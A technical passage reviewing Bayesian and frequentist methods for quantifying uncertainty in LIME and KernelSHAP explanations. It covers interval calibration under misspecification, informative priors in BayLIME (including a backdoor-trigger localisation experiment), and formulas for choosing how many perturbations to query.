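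Statisticians call a target like φ* a pseudo-true value, meaning the best fit within a model that is known to be wrong. *True and Pseudo True Parameters* (2024), an economics paper, points out that guarantees about pseudo-true values don't establish how those values relate to the quantity originally of interest. For someone who wants to know what would happen if a particular feature changed, that relationship matters most, and the coverage experiment doesn't test it.

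### Why the width can be wrong

Even as statements about sampling error, the intervals have no guarantee of being calibrated. Since the black box is deterministic, the error term is all misfit, which looks random only because the user draws the perturbations at random. Write the misfit as e(z) = f(z) − φ*ᵀz. Leaving out the ridge penalty, the sampling error of the coefficients is

$$\hat\phi-\phi^{*}=A^{-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi(z_i)\,e(z_i)\,z_i,\qquad A=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi(z_i)\,z_iz_i^{T}.$$

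If one drew new perturbations many times, the variance of this error would be approximately

$$A^{-1}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi(z_i)^2e(z_i)^2z_iz_i^{T}\Big]A^{-1}.$$

This is the sandwich variance, so named because the middle term sits between two copies of A⁻¹. The posterior variance is s²A⁻¹. The two agree if the squared misfit at each perturbation averages σ²/π(z), as the BayesLIME likelihood assumes. Otherwise, either can be larger.

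Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved a general version of this result. When the model is wrong, the posterior still concentrates around the best-fitting parameters as the data grow, but its variance generally differs from the sandwich variance, so the credible intervals are centred correctly but generally have the wrong width. In their example, the model assumes that the data have a variance of 1, but the true variance differs. If the true standard deviation is 2, a 95% credible interval for the mean contains the true mean only 67% of the time. If the true standard deviation is 0.5, coverage is above 99.9%.

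BayesLIME avoids this mistake by estimating σ² from the data. But a single estimated variance can only correct the overall size of the errors. If the model's assumption about how misfit varies between perturbations is wrong, more perturbations won't fix the coverage.

One remedy is to replace the posterior with a normal distribution that has the same centre but uses the sandwich variance. Müller (2013) proposed this in *Risk of Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models, and the Sandwich Covariance Matrix* and showed that in large samples it generally lowers the expected loss from inferences about the pseudo-true value. BayesLIME could do this without extra queries, since the residuals and weights are already available.

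With 100 perturbations, though, the sandwich estimate may itself be poor. Hoff and Wakefield (2012), in *Bayesian sandwich posteriors for pseudo-true parameters*, warn that intervals based on it can be unreliable in small samples, partly because they are computed as if the estimated variance were exact. Their version averages over the uncertainty in the variance, which improved calibration in a small simulation.

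### How large the errors could be

The two calculations below apply the formulas above to simple cases to show how far coverage could fall. Neither calculation comes from the published papers.

For the first, suppose that the size of the misfit is unrelated to the weights, so that the surrogate is equally wrong near the input and far from it. Suppose also that the weights are roughly unrelated to which features are present. The true variance then exceeds the stated variance by the factor

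$$\frac{\text{mean}(\pi^2)}{\text{mean}(\pi)^2}.$$

The factor is 1 when all weights are equal and grows as they become more uneven. If half the perturbations have a weight of 0.9 and half have 0.1, the mean weight is 0.5 and the mean squared weight is 0.41, so the factor is 0.41/0.5² = 1.64. The true standard deviation is then 1.28 times the stated one, so a 95% interval contains the true value about 87% of the time.

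LIME's weights are usually less uneven than this. Suppose an image has 20 superpixels, each present with probability one half, and the weights use the cosine distance. With a kernel width of 0.5, the factor is 1.03 and coverage falls only to 94.6%. With a width of 0.25, the factor is 1.39 and coverage falls to about 90%. The kernel width therefore affects the intervals' calibration as well as the neighbourhood they describe.

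KernelSHAP's weights vary more. With eight features, a perturbation with one feature present has 20 times the weight of one with four. This may partly explain why BayesSHAP did worse on the tables, although an implementation that draws perturbations in proportion to their weights avoids the problem. If misfit grows even faster with distance than the model assumes, the intervals are too wide instead of too narrow.

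The second calculation estimates the error variance. A regression that fits d coefficients to N perturbations also fits some of the error, so its residuals are smaller than the errors around the target coefficients. Classical regression corrects for this by dividing the sum of squared residuals by N − d, but the formula for s² divides by N. With N = 100 and d = 20, the estimated variance is 20% too small, and a 95% interval contains the target coefficient about 92% of the time.

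This does not yet include the squared coefficients, which the prior adds to s², widening the interval. If the coefficients are typically about as large as σ, their scale under the prior, their squares add up to about 20σ² and make up for the missing 20%. If they are all close to zero, coverage stays near 92%. If they are typically twice as large as σ, the intervals are too wide, with coverage of about 98% even after allowing for the ridge penalty's effect on the estimates.

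BayesLIME's average of 95% may therefore come partly from errors that cancel. These errors depend on the kernel, the number of features and the size of the coefficients, which differ between applications, so they may not always cancel.

### Tests by other researchers

Few independent studies have tested these intervals. No published study seems to have repeated Slack and colleagues' experiment on other black boxes, with freely drawn perturbations and unrounded predictions. Two studies tested the methods under harder conditions, and both found much lower coverage.

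In *Uncertainty Quantification for Local Model Explanations Without Model Access*, Ahn, Grana and colleagues (2023) considered users who have a fixed set of inputs and predictions and cannot query the black box. They adapted BayesLIME to this setting and let it fit polynomials as well as straight lines. They used a wavy function with a gradient they could calculate as the black box, and counted how often the intervals contained the true gradient. Unlike Slack and colleagues' experiment, this test counts the surrogate's misfit to the black box as an error.

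BayesLIME's coverage stayed below 80% unless the intervals were impractically wide. Standard confidence intervals from classical regression had a similar limit, so the problem is probably the two methods' shared assumption that misfit behaves like random noise around a correct model. Ahn and colleagues got higher coverage from a bootstrap, which refits the surrogate to many random subsets of the data and uses the spread of the results.

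They acknowledge that the comparison isn't like for like, because BayesLIME was designed for users who can query the black box as often as they like. Such users can draw perturbations very close to the input, where a smooth function is nearly linear and the target coefficients are close to the gradient. The result is therefore more relevant to users with a fixed dataset or a wide neighbourhood than to typical BayesLIME users.

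*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026) reports the more recent test. The black box was Laya, a language model that reads a short text and returns a probability for each option on a list. Brom divided each text into at most eight words or groups of words, so there were at most 256 combinations to query, few enough to calculate the exact Shapley values instead of approximating them with a long run. He then rounded the model's probabilities to two decimals, because some commercial models return only rounded probabilities, and checked how often 90% intervals contained the exact values.

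BayesSHAP's intervals contained the true values only 30.7% of the time for Portuguese texts and 33.3% for English ones. When Brom measured the effects in log-odds instead of probabilities, coverage fell to 24.2% and 22.8%. Covert and Lee's version of KernelSHAP, which also gives intervals, covered 59.2% and 63.2% on the same rounded predictions. Without rounding, its coverage was about 90%, as it should be.

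Rounding clearly reduces coverage a lot. A probability rounded to 1.00 could have been 0.996 or 0.99999, a large difference in log-odds, and no interval method can recover the lost precision. But Covert and Lee's method covered the exact values about twice as often as BayesSHAP, which suggests that rounding isn't the whole problem. A comparison on unrounded predictions would be needed to separate the effect of rounding from that of the interval method.

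Brom's Bayesian model, which fits single words and pairs of words, shows how the choice of simulated data can make a calibration test misleading. When he simulated data from the model's prior, its 90% intervals covered 90.3% of the true values. When he simulated from coefficients fitted to real texts, coverage fell to 81%, and on the real rounded predictions it was 63.8% for Portuguese and 71.8% for English. A correct Bayesian calculation is calibrated on average over cases drawn from its own prior, so simulating from the prior mainly checks the code. Slack and colleagues' test is more informative because they used real black-box models.

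### Coverage for one input and one feature

The percentages in Slack and colleagues' table are averages over many inputs and all their features, but a user has one input to explain. An average of 95% could mean 95% coverage for every input, or 100% for half of them and 90% for the rest. The failures would probably cluster where the black box is least linear, which is also where a user most needs a reliable interval.

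*Localized conformal inference for individual treatment effects* (2026) explains that if the inputs vary continuously, no method whose prediction intervals have a finite expected length can guarantee a given coverage at every input without further assumptions. This limit applies when there is little or no data at exactly that input. With a local surrogate, the user can query the black box around one input as often as the budget allows, and so can measure the coverage for that input directly.

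Slack and colleagues already had enough queries to measure coverage for a single input. They could have split its 10,000 reference perturbations into 100 batches of 100, computed intervals from each batch and counted how many contained the reference coefficients. That would give each coefficient's coverage with a standard error of about two percentage points. Inputs with too much coverage should be counted separately from inputs with too little, so that the errors don't cancel. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) proposes separate measures of overcoverage and undercoverage for prediction intervals.

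Averaging coverage over features can hide an even more important failure. Suppose one of 20 features has a coefficient of 4σ and the rest have no effect. Each feature is present in half of the 100 perturbations, the weights are all 0.5, and the errors behave exactly as the model assumes. The ridge penalty then shrinks the large coefficient by roughly 8%, slightly more than one posterior standard deviation, so its interval contains the target only about 80% of the time. The other 19 intervals contain their targets slightly more than 95% of the time, so the average is still about 95%. The table would therefore show perfect calibration, even though the interval for the only feature with an effect misses four times as often as it should.

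It's unclear how common this is in practice, since Slack and colleagues don't report coverage separately for the most important features. That would be simple to add to the experiment. Using more perturbations would reduce the problem, because the shrinkage falls faster than the interval's width.

### From intervals to rankings

Users often read an explanation as a ranking, but calibrated intervals for single coefficients don't guarantee that the ranking is right. With 20 superpixels, 95% intervals miss one target per photograph on average. If the misses were independent, all 20 intervals would be correct for only 36% of photographs. To be at least 95% sure that all 20 are correct, a user could raise the level of each interval to 99.75%, which makes it about 1.5 times as wide.

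A claim about the top feature doesn't require that much. In the COMPAS example, Slack and colleagues inferred that "Female" was the most important feature because its interval was clearly separated from the others. A more direct method draws many sets of coefficients from the joint posterior and counts how often each feature has the largest absolute value. This gives the posterior probability that a feature ranks first and accounts for correlations between coefficients.

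However, the resulting probability is only as accurate as the posterior. In the earlier case, where half the weights are 0.9 and half are 0.1, suppose one coefficient exceeds another by 1.5 posterior standard deviations of their difference. The posterior probability that it is larger is 93%, but with the correct variance it would be 88%. Slack and colleagues did not test these probabilities or check how often the feature with the highest estimate was also the highest in the 10,000-perturbation reference. The second test would need no new queries.

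Another way to check a ranking is to repeat the run. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports a median rank correlation between two runs of 0.997 for KernelSHAP and 0.944 for LIME, where 1 means an identical order. Both values are high, but with ten features, four or five swaps between neighbours in the ranking would give a correlation of about 0.944, and one of those swaps could be at the top. Comparing runs also can't reveal an error that every run shares, such as the one in Zhang and colleagues' synthetic data.

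## BayLIME: putting prior knowledge into the explanation

BayesLIME's prior centres every coefficient on zero, so users cannot include what they already know about the black box. BayLIME lets them choose the centre and strength of the prior. Zhao and colleagues developed it independently of BayesLIME, posting a preprint in 2020 and publishing it in 2021 at UAI, a conference on uncertainty in artificial intelligence. Slack and colleagues left LIME's coefficients unchanged and added intervals, whereas Zhao and colleagues wanted to improve the coefficients themselves, to make them vary less between runs, depend less on the kernel width and describe the black box more faithfully.

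### The posterior as a weighted sum

The first section gave BayLIME's posterior mean for one coefficient. With several, μ₀ has one entry per feature, λ and α are still the precisions of the prior and the error, and the posterior mean is

$$\mu_n=(\lambda I+\alpha Z^{T}WZ)^{-1}\left(\lambda\mu_0+\alpha Z^{T}WZ\,\hat\phi_{LS}\right),$$

and the posterior covariance is the inverse matrix at the front. With a single numerical feature and equal proximity weights w, this reduces to the earlier average, in which the prior mean and the least-squares estimate have weights proportional to λ and αwn. A superpixel is absent from about half of the perturbations, and those contain no information about its coefficient in a model without an intercept, so αwn/2 replaces αwn.

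BayLIME has three options. With no prior knowledge, μ₀ is zero, and the software fits λ and α to the values that make the observed predictions most probable. With partial prior knowledge, the user supplies μ₀ and λ, and the software fits only α. With full prior knowledge, the user supplies all three.

The first option is close to BayesLIME. Both are ridge regressions with a penalty of λ/α. BayesLIME sets this penalty to 1, while BayLIME estimates λ and α from the data. BayLIME then treats those estimates as exact, so its posterior is normal, with lighter tails than BayesLIME's t distribution.

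Zhao and colleagues describe λ as the number of data points behind the prior, which is correct only if α is 1. Each perturbation adds αw to the precision, so a prior with precision λ is worth λ/(αw) perturbations. *Prior sample size extensions for assessing prior impact and prior--likelihood discordance* (2014) uses the same ratio of precisions to measure a prior's size, but calls that size nominal because the prior's real influence also depends on how far it conflicts with the data. For example, if a surrogate for predicted probabilities has a typical error of 0.1, then α is 100, and a prior with λ = 50 is worth half a perturbation at weight 1 rather than 50.

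### Where the priors came from

Zhao and colleagues tried three sources of prior knowledge. The simplest was a set of earlier LIME explanations of similar inputs. They used the average importance of each feature as μ₀ and the number of inputs as λ. They acknowledge they have no rigorous definition of "similar".

λ should reflect how much the coefficients vary between inputs, not the number of inputs. Averaging over more inputs improves the estimate of the average coefficient, but the input being explained can still differ from that average. If the coefficients of 20 similar inputs have a standard deviation of 0.1, λ should be about 95, and for a standard deviation of 0.5 it should be about 4. Using earlier LIME explanations as the prior also carries over any error that LIME makes on all of them, such as the one in Zhang and colleagues' synthetic data.

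The second source was Grad-CAM, which uses an image classifier's gradients to produce a heatmap of the pixels that mattered. Zhao and colleagues averaged the heatmap over each superpixel and rescaled the result to match the surrogate's coefficients. For λ, they treated each feature map in the network's last convolutional layer as one perturbation, weighted by the map's side length divided by the image's. Inception V3 produces 2,048 maps of 8 × 8 from a 299 × 299 image, so λ = 2,048 × 8/299 = 54.8. This calculation rests on an analogy and does not measure how accurate Grad-CAM is. Grad-CAM also needs access to the network's internals, so this version of BayLIME does not work on a true black box.

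The third source was NeuralCleanse, which detects backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker trains into a model so that a small pattern, called the trigger, causes a misclassification the attacker chose. NeuralCleanse reconstructs a possible trigger for each class and looks for one that is unusually small. Zhao and colleagues blurred that reconstruction into a heatmap, so that nearby pixels also received some importance, and set λ to the number of classes.

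### Agreement between runs

To measure consistency, Zhao and colleagues explained the same prediction 200 times and calculated Kendall's W, which is 1 if every run ranks the features identically and 0 if the rankings have nothing in common. On the Boston house-price data, LIME's consistency was low when it used fewer than about 200 perturbations. BayLIME without prior knowledge was indistinguishable from LIME, as expected, since both use only the perturbations. An informative prior made BayLIME more consistent, and increasing λ/α from 20 to 200 improved consistency further. Two settings with different values of λ and α but the same ratio of 20 gave nearly identical results. The patterns were the same for images.

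The improvement was almost guaranteed, because all 200 runs used the same prior. An explainer that ignored the black box and always returned μ₀ would have a Kendall's W of 1. The experiment therefore confirms that the prior reduces variation, but does not show that the prior is useful.

In some settings, agreement between runs first fell as the number of perturbations grew, then rose again. With very few perturbations, every run returns roughly the prior's ranking. As the number grows, the data influence the ranking more, and their sampling error makes the runs differ. Agreement rises again once there are enough perturbations for the least-squares estimates to be similar across runs.

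Zhao and colleagues explain this in words, but the one-feature formula also shows roughly where the low point is. Let D = αwn be the precision of the data. If the errors behave as the model assumes, the least-squares estimate has a variance of 1/D across runs, and the posterior mean has a variance of

$$\left(\frac{D}{\lambda+D}\right)^2\frac1D=\frac{D}{(\lambda+D)^2},$$

which is largest when D = λ, so the runs differ most when the prior and the data have equal weight. With λ = 100, the standard deviation across runs is 0.029 for D = 10, 0.050 for D = 100 and 0.029 again for D = 1,000. The lowest Kendall's W need not be at exactly the same point, because rankings also depend on how far apart the coefficients are. A fall in agreement is not a reason to stop querying, since it may only mean that the explanation has started to depend on the black box.

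A later comparison found that BayLIME was less stable than LIME. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, ran several LIME variants on eight tabular datasets and measured stability by the average cosine similarity between repeated explanations. A score of 1 means that the coefficients always point in the same direction. BayLIME scored between 0.910 and 0.951, while LIME with an ordinary linear surrogate scored between 0.980 and 0.999.

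They used only the default prior, centred on zero, so they did not test informative priors. Their result still conflicts with Zhao and colleagues' finding that this version of BayLIME behaves like LIME. BayLIME's surrogate also fitted the black box better than LIME's on the breast cancer data, with an R² of 0.739 compared with 0.527. That gap is surprisingly large for two linear models with the same perturbation and weighting scheme, so some other setting probably differed.

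### Robustness to the kernel width

In the second experiment, Zhao and colleagues drew 5,000 random pairs of kernel widths and used around 1,000 perturbations per explanation to keep sampling error small. For each pair, they divided the distance between the two explanations by the difference in width, then took the median across all pairs. The median was similar for LIME and BayLIME without prior knowledge, and clearly lower for BayLIME with informative priors.

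This test has the same weakness as the first. The prior does not depend on the kernel width, so giving it any weight makes the explanation less sensitive to the width, even if the prior is inaccurate. Changing the width also changes the target coefficients, so a stable explanation may mask a real difference between narrow and wide neighbourhoods. Users who want to know whether their conclusion depends on the width would learn more by comparing LIME's coefficients at several widths.

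### Tests that a bad prior could fail

Zhao and colleagues' evidence on fidelity is more informative, because a bad prior would lower the scores. The deletion test removes superpixels, starting with those ranked most important, and tracks how quickly the probability of the predicted class falls. A smaller area under the probability curve is better. The insertion test adds superpixels in the same order, and a larger area is better.

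They ran both tests with Grad-CAM priors on three image classifiers, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs for each number of perturbations from 50 to 500. BayLIME did better than LIME and KernelSHAP, though its lead over LIME narrowed as the number of perturbations grew and the prior lost influence. Grad-CAM alone beat BayLIME only with extremely few perturbations. From about 100 to 400 perturbations, BayLIME had the best scores, and the prior added almost no computing time because Grad-CAM runs quickly. The combination therefore contained information that neither source had alone. However, the comparison with LIME is somewhat uneven because only BayLIME could use the network's gradients.

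In the backdoor experiment, the correct explanation was known to be the trigger. Zhao and colleagues explained the predictions of two traffic-sign classifiers, backdoored by the BadNet and TrojanAttack attacks, on 500 images containing the trigger. They measured the overlap between the highlighted pixels and the trigger (their shared area divided by their combined area) and the average distance from the highlighted pixels to the trigger, as a fraction of the image's diagonal.

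| Backdoor | Measure | NeuralCleanse | LIME | BayLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | Overlap (higher is better) | 0.000 | 0.385 | 0.406 |
| BadNet | Distance (lower is better) | 0.121 | 0.212 | 0.178 |
| TrojanAttack | Overlap (higher is better) | 0.150 | 0.599 | 0.637 |
| TrojanAttack | Distance (lower is better) | 0.011 | 0.072 | 0.049 |

BayLIME had the best overlap for both backdoors, but it improved on LIME by only about 6%, and the results table has no standard errors. The BadNet result shows that a prior can help even when it is wrong in detail. NeuralCleanse missed the trigger completely but still improved the explanation. Its reconstruction was close to the trigger, so the blurred heatmap probably raised the importance of the right pixels.

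### A confident prior that is wrong

The following example is not from Zhao and colleagues' paper. Suppose a feature's target coefficient is 0.5 and the least-squares estimate equals it exactly, with αwn = 300. The user's prior has a mean of 0.1 and λ = 100. The posterior mean is 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.40, and the posterior precision is 400, which gives a 95% credible interval of 0.40 ± 0.098.

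| Source | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Prior alone | 0.10 | −0.096 to 0.296 |
| Data alone | 0.50 | 0.387 to 0.613 |
| Posterior | 0.40 | 0.302 to 0.498 |

The posterior interval excludes the correct value, and it is the narrowest of the three even though the other two do not overlap. *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* (2021) describes this as a general problem with normal priors and normal errors, in which the posterior falls between the prior and the data and is consistent with neither.

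The interval would have had the same width if the prior mean had been 0.5, matching the data. Walter and Augustin (2009), in *Bayesian Linear Regression*, show that when the error variance is known, the posterior variance does not depend on how far the prior mean is from the data. Walter and Coolen (2016), in *Sets of Priors Reflecting Prior-Data Conflict and Agreement*, call the result "a false sense of certainty".

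Fitting α, as in BayLIME's partial option, helps very little. The conflict between the prior and the data makes the surrogate's errors larger, which lowers α and widens the interval. But a lower α also gives the data less weight, which moves the estimate towards the wrong prior. If the data in the example came from 100 perturbations with a weight of 0.12 each, the fitted result would be about 0.398 ± 0.099.

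If the user repeats the run many times with new perturbations and the same prior, the posterior means have a standard deviation of 0.043, compared with 0.058 for the least-squares estimates, so BayLIME is more consistent. But its estimates are centred on 0.40, and their root mean square error is 0.109, almost twice that of least squares. Only 48% of the 95% credible intervals contain the target coefficient. With ten times as many perturbations, coverage would still be only about 89%.

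Zhao and colleagues did not test the coverage of BayLIME's intervals, and they left the question of how to use the posterior's confidence to future work.

A wrong prior on one feature can also distort the estimates for others. Suppose two superpixels are each present in half of the perturbations, independently of each other. Both have least-squares estimates of 0.5 with the same precision as before, and the surrogate has no intercept. If the prior mean is 0.1 for the first and 0.5 for the second, the posterior means are 0.38 and 0.54. The second estimate is too high, even though its prior mean was right, because it offsets the first, which is too low. An unpenalised intercept would remove the distortion in this case.

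Zhao and colleagues anticipate the objection that BayLIME might give explanations that are "consistently and robustly bad". They reply that users can never be certain whether a prior is good. In their view, "the prior is simply a piece of evidence", and discarding evidence without a sound reason would be unwise. They say users should leave out a prior that has been proven untrustworthy, but they reject choosing one because it produces explanations that people like.

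The reply is right that a prior does not have to be accurate to be useful. In the one-feature example, the prior reduces the typical error whenever its mean is within about 0.15 of the target coefficient. But a prior's weight has to match its reliability, and Zhao and colleagues set λ by counting inputs, feature maps or classes when they could have measured that reliability. A user can compare the prior means with the coefficients from a very long run for a sample of inputs, then set λ to one over the mean squared difference. A source that is typically wrong by 0.2 would get a λ of 25.

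Users can also check for a conflict before combining the two sources. In the example, the prior mean and the least-squares estimate are 0.4 apart, and the standard deviation of that difference should be √(1/100 + 1/300) = 0.115. A gap of 3.5 standard deviations would occur by chance in about one run in 1,900, so the user has good reason to doubt the prior.

Walter and Coolen's remedy is to use a set of priors with different strengths, so that the range of posterior results widens when the prior and the data disagree. They develop it for proportions, but it also works here. If λ ranges from 10 to 100, the posterior mean ranges from 0.40 to 0.49, and the credible intervals together cover 0.30 to 0.60, which includes the target. If the prior mean were 0.5, every λ would give a posterior mean of 0.5.

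## Estimating how many perturbations are needed

The right number of perturbations depends on how nonlinear the black box is around the input, which users don't know in advance. Credible intervals let them decide during the run. Slack and colleagues first fit the surrogate to a small set of S seed perturbations. They then estimate how many more queries will bring the intervals to a requested width r, and call this number perturbations-to-go:

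$$G=\frac{4s_S^2}{\bar\pi\,(r/1.96)^2}-S .$$

Here s_S² is the error variance s² estimated from the seeds, π̄ is their average proximity weight, and 1.96 is the multiplier for a 95% interval. Doubling the error variance doubles the total number of perturbations, G + S, and halving r quadruples it.

### The derivation

The posterior variance of one coefficient is approximately s²Vⱼⱼ, where V = (ZᵀWZ + I)⁻¹, so the task is to predict Vⱼⱼ for N perturbations. Suppose that each of the d features is present with probability one half, independently of the others, and that the weights are unrelated to which features are present. Each diagonal entry of ZᵀWZ is the total weight of the perturbations that contain one particular feature. About half of them do, so the expected value is Nπ̄/2. Each off-diagonal entry is the total weight of those that contain two particular features, which is about a quarter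 of them, or Nπ̄/4. If J is a d × d matrix of ones, the expected matrix is

$$\mathbb{E}[Z^{T}WZ]=\frac{N\bar\pi}{4}(I+J).$$

The next step is to replace ZᵀWZ with this expected value, drop the ridge penalty and invert:

$$V\approx\frac{4}{N\bar\pi}\left(I-\frac{J}{d+1}\right),\qquad V_{jj}\approx\frac{4}{N\bar\pi}\cdot\frac{d}{d+1}.$$

Slack and colleagues' appendix has N/(N+1) in place of d/(d+1). They seem to have used the number of perturbations as the size of the matrix, although the matrix has one row per feature. Because N is large, they round N/(N+1) to 1, which leaves a posterior variance of 4s²/(π̄N). They treat the posterior as normal, set its standard deviation to r/1.96 and solve for N. Finally, they subtract S because the seeds stay in the fit.

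The slip has little effect on the result. It makes the total 5% too high with 20 features and 12.5% too high with eight. If the surrogate has an unpenalised intercept, the published formula is correct, because Vⱼⱼ is then 4/(Nπ̄) without the extra factor.

The slip matters more to a user who wants to compare two features. In the appendix's version of V, the off-diagonal entries shrink so quickly that the coefficients are almost independent, but without an intercept their correlation is actually −1/d. The variance of the difference between two coefficients is 8s²/(π̄N), with or without an intercept, so narrowing the interval for a difference to a given width takes twice the total number of perturbations given by the published formula.

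### Width or half-width

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations on either side of its centre. In the formula, r is therefore the interval's half-width, although Slack and colleagues call it the width.

Suppose that 200 seeds give s² = 0.02 and an average weight of 0.5. The intervals at that point are about ±0.055. With r = 0.02, the formula gives

$$\frac{4\times0.02}{0.5\times(0.02/1.96)^2}-200=1{,}537-200=1{,}337 .$$

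After about 1,340 more perturbations, the intervals will be ±0.02. A user who wanted a full width of 0.02, or ±0.01, would need about 5,950 more instead of 1,340. Using the formula as written would give this user intervals twice as wide as intended.

In the tint library, *Source code for tint.attr.models.bayes_linear* also divides the requested width by 1.96. This matches the rest of the module, which reports credible intervals as half-widths. The module's intercept removes the d/(d+1) factor. The function does not subtract the 200 existing seeds, so the 1,537 it returns in this example is a total, and a user who adds that many perturbations will query more than necessary. It also uses 1.96 whatever interval level the user chooses. For 90% intervals, the correct multiplier is 1.645, so the function's total is 42% too high.

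### The assumptions

The table lists the assumptions behind the formula and how much each could matter with 20 features. The figures come from repeating the derivation with one assumption changed at a time, not from Slack and colleagues.

| Assumption | Effect if it fails |
|---|---|
| Each feature is present with probability one half, independently of the others | If all numbers of present features are equally likely, the 4 in the formula should be about 5.7 |
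| The weights are unrelated to which features are present | The 4 should be about 4.1 for LIME's image weights with a kernel width of 0.25, and about 6.7 for KernelSHAP's weights |
| The ridge penalty is negligible | With an average weight of 0.5 and 1,500 perturbations, the total is less than 1% too high |
| ZᵀWZ equals its expected value | With 1,500 perturbations, the total is about 1% too low |
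| The posterior is normal, not a t distribution | Negligible beyond a few hundred perturbations |
| The seeds' s² and average weight hold for the whole run | With 200 seeds, chance alone typically changes s², and so the total, by about 10% |

For BayesLIME on images, the last assumption is the main source of error. The initial s² has random error and also tends to be too low, because the surrogate has fitted 20 coefficients to only 200 seeds. A user can reduce both problems by recalculating G partway through the run.

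The first two assumptions are unnecessary, because the posterior variance falls in proportion to 1/N under any fixed sampling rule once the data outweigh the ridge penalty. If the interval for a feature is ±h after S seeds, the total needed for ±r is simply

$$N\approx S\left(\frac{h}{r}\right)^2 .$$

In the example, h is 0.0554, so N is 200 × 2.77², or 1,537 again. This version uses the matrix V the user has already computed, so it accounts for the sampling rule and weights actually used. It also gives a separate estimate for each feature, so the user can stop once the features of interest have narrow enough intervals.

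For an input with few features, the user may not need an estimate. With ten features, the user could query all 1,024 combinations once, which is fewer than the 1,537 perturbations in the example and would leave no sampling error.

### Slack and colleagues' tests

Slack and colleagues tested the formula on 100 MNIST images of the digit 4. For each image, they drew 200 seeds, calculated perturbations-to-go for six requested widths, and ran BayesLIME with the estimated number of perturbations. The resulting widths closely matched the requested ones. The estimates ranged from 200 to 20,000, so no single number would have suited every image and width.

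They repeated the test with BayesLIME and BayesSHAP on ImageNet photographs of French bulldogs and again found a good match. This time they used a smaller range of widths, because the narrowest ones required a very large number of perturbations.

The close match suggests that Slack and colleagues measured half-widths in these tests, because applying the published formula and measuring full widths would have given about twice the requested values. The match for BayesSHAP is more surprising, because with KernelSHAP's weights and 20 superpixels, the intervals should be about 30% wider than requested. The implementation probably handles the weights or the sampling differently from the derivation.

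Both widths in the comparison come from the same model, so they would match just as closely if every interval were too narrow by the same factor. A user who wants a given real precision may therefore need more perturbations than the formula gives. If the true variance is 1.39 times the stated one, as in the earlier calculation for a narrow kernel, the total number of perturbations should be 39% higher.

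The formula also gives the highest estimates for the inputs that a linear surrogate fits worst. If s² is ten times as high for one image as for another, the first image needs ten times as many perturbations to reach the same width, and the extra perturbations don't reduce the misfit. When the estimate is very high, a user might do better to use the queries on a narrower neighbourhood or a more flexible surrogate.

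The formula also doesn't guarantee the requested precision. *GLIME* (2023) proves how many perturbations are enough to bring LIME's coefficients within ε of their limit with a chosen probability. The number is proportional to 1/ε², as in Slack and colleagues' formula, but it also grows with d⁵ × 2⁴ᵈ. For d = 20 superpixels, 2⁴ᵈ alone is about 10²⁴, while only about a million different perturbations exist. The number is too large to use in planning a run because the guarantee has to hold for the worst possible black box.

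### Stopping when the order of features is stable

An absolute width is hard to choose without knowing how large the coefficients are. An interval of ±0.02 is narrow for a coefficient of 0.3 but too wide to determine the sign of a coefficient of 0.01. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) avoid this choice in *S-LIME* by adding perturbations until a repeat run would probably select the same features in the same order. They call their approach a "frequentist counterpart" to Slack and colleagues' method because it needs no prior or posterior.

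S-LIME builds on the lasso, LIME's feature-selection step, which adds features one at a time. The first is the feature most correlated with the black box's predictions, and the next is the one most correlated with what the surrogate has not yet explained. At each step, S-LIME compares the two strongest candidates, whose estimated correlations are ĉ₁ and ĉ₂. It accepts the stronger one if

$$\hat c_1-\hat c_2>Z_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{2\hat v}{n}},$$

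where v̂/n is the estimated variance of the difference after n perturbations, and Z_α is 1.645 for a one-sided test at the 5% level. The variance is doubled because the comparison is with a second run, which would have its own sampling error.

If the difference is too small, S-LIME calculates a new sample size,

$$n'=n\left(\frac{Z_\alpha}{Z_p}\right)^2,$$

where Z_p is the observed difference divided by the square root in the test. For example, if 1,000 perturbations give a Z_p of 0.8, the new sample size is about 4,200. S-LIME then draws more perturbations and starts the selection again. Two features with exactly equal effects could keep this going indefinitely, so the user also sets a maximum.

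Zhou and colleagues measured stability with the Jaccard index, the number of features that two runs both select divided by the number that at least one of them selects. They explained 50 predictions of a random forest trained on breast cancer data, 20 times each. The average index rose from 0.90 with LIME to 0.98 with S-LIME for the top feature, and from 0.80 to 0.84 for the top five. The gains were much larger for a recurrent neural network that predicted sepsis from 600 features (25 variables recorded over 24 hours). In two randomly chosen patients, the index for the top five features rose from 0.26 to 1.00 for one and from 0.18 to 0.78 for the other.

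LIME used only 1,000 perturbations in these comparisons, while S-LIME could use up to 10,000 for the random forest and 100,000 for the neural network. Much of the improvement must come from the extra queries, and LIME might have been just as stable with a fixed sample of the same size. The advantage of S-LIME is that the user doesn't have to guess the sample size, and sampling can stop early on easy inputs.

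The test also applies its confidence level to each selection separately, not to the whole list. If five selections each have a 95% chance of being repeated, independently of one another, a second run will repeat all five only 77% of the time. In practice most selections have a higher chance than that, but a user who wants the whole list to be stable should choose a stricter level.

The number of perturbations needed depends heavily on how the surrogate chooses its features. In one example, Zhou and colleagues applied the lasso to the noiseless linear function x₁ + 0.75x₂ + 0.7x₃, with independent features. Even with 1,000 samples, the lasso selected x₃ before x₂ in about 20% of runs, and S-LIME's test could not separate them. But least squares recovers this function's coefficients exactly from a few points. After 1,000 equally weighted samples, BayesLIME's intervals would be about ±0.003,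 far smaller than the 0.05 gap between the coefficients of x₂ and x₃.

In this example, a user following perturbations-to-go would stop sampling, while one following S-LIME would draw more samples. Both choices are reasonable, because the lasso's selection is unstable here even though the least-squares coefficients are stable. If a user first selects features with the lasso and then applies BayesLIME to those features, the intervals leave out the uncertainty about the selection, and perturbations-to-go will be too low. If the surrogate keeps every feature, S-LIME's test may require many queries that aren't needed to estimate the coefficients.

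### Forecasting convergence for KernelSHAP

Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, judge precision relative to the spread of the Shapley values. Their method stops sampling when the largest standard deviation among the estimates is below a fraction t of the gap between the largest and smallest values. If t = 0.01 and the values range from −0.1 to 0.3, every standard deviation must be below 0.004, which corresponds to a 95% interval of about ±0.008.

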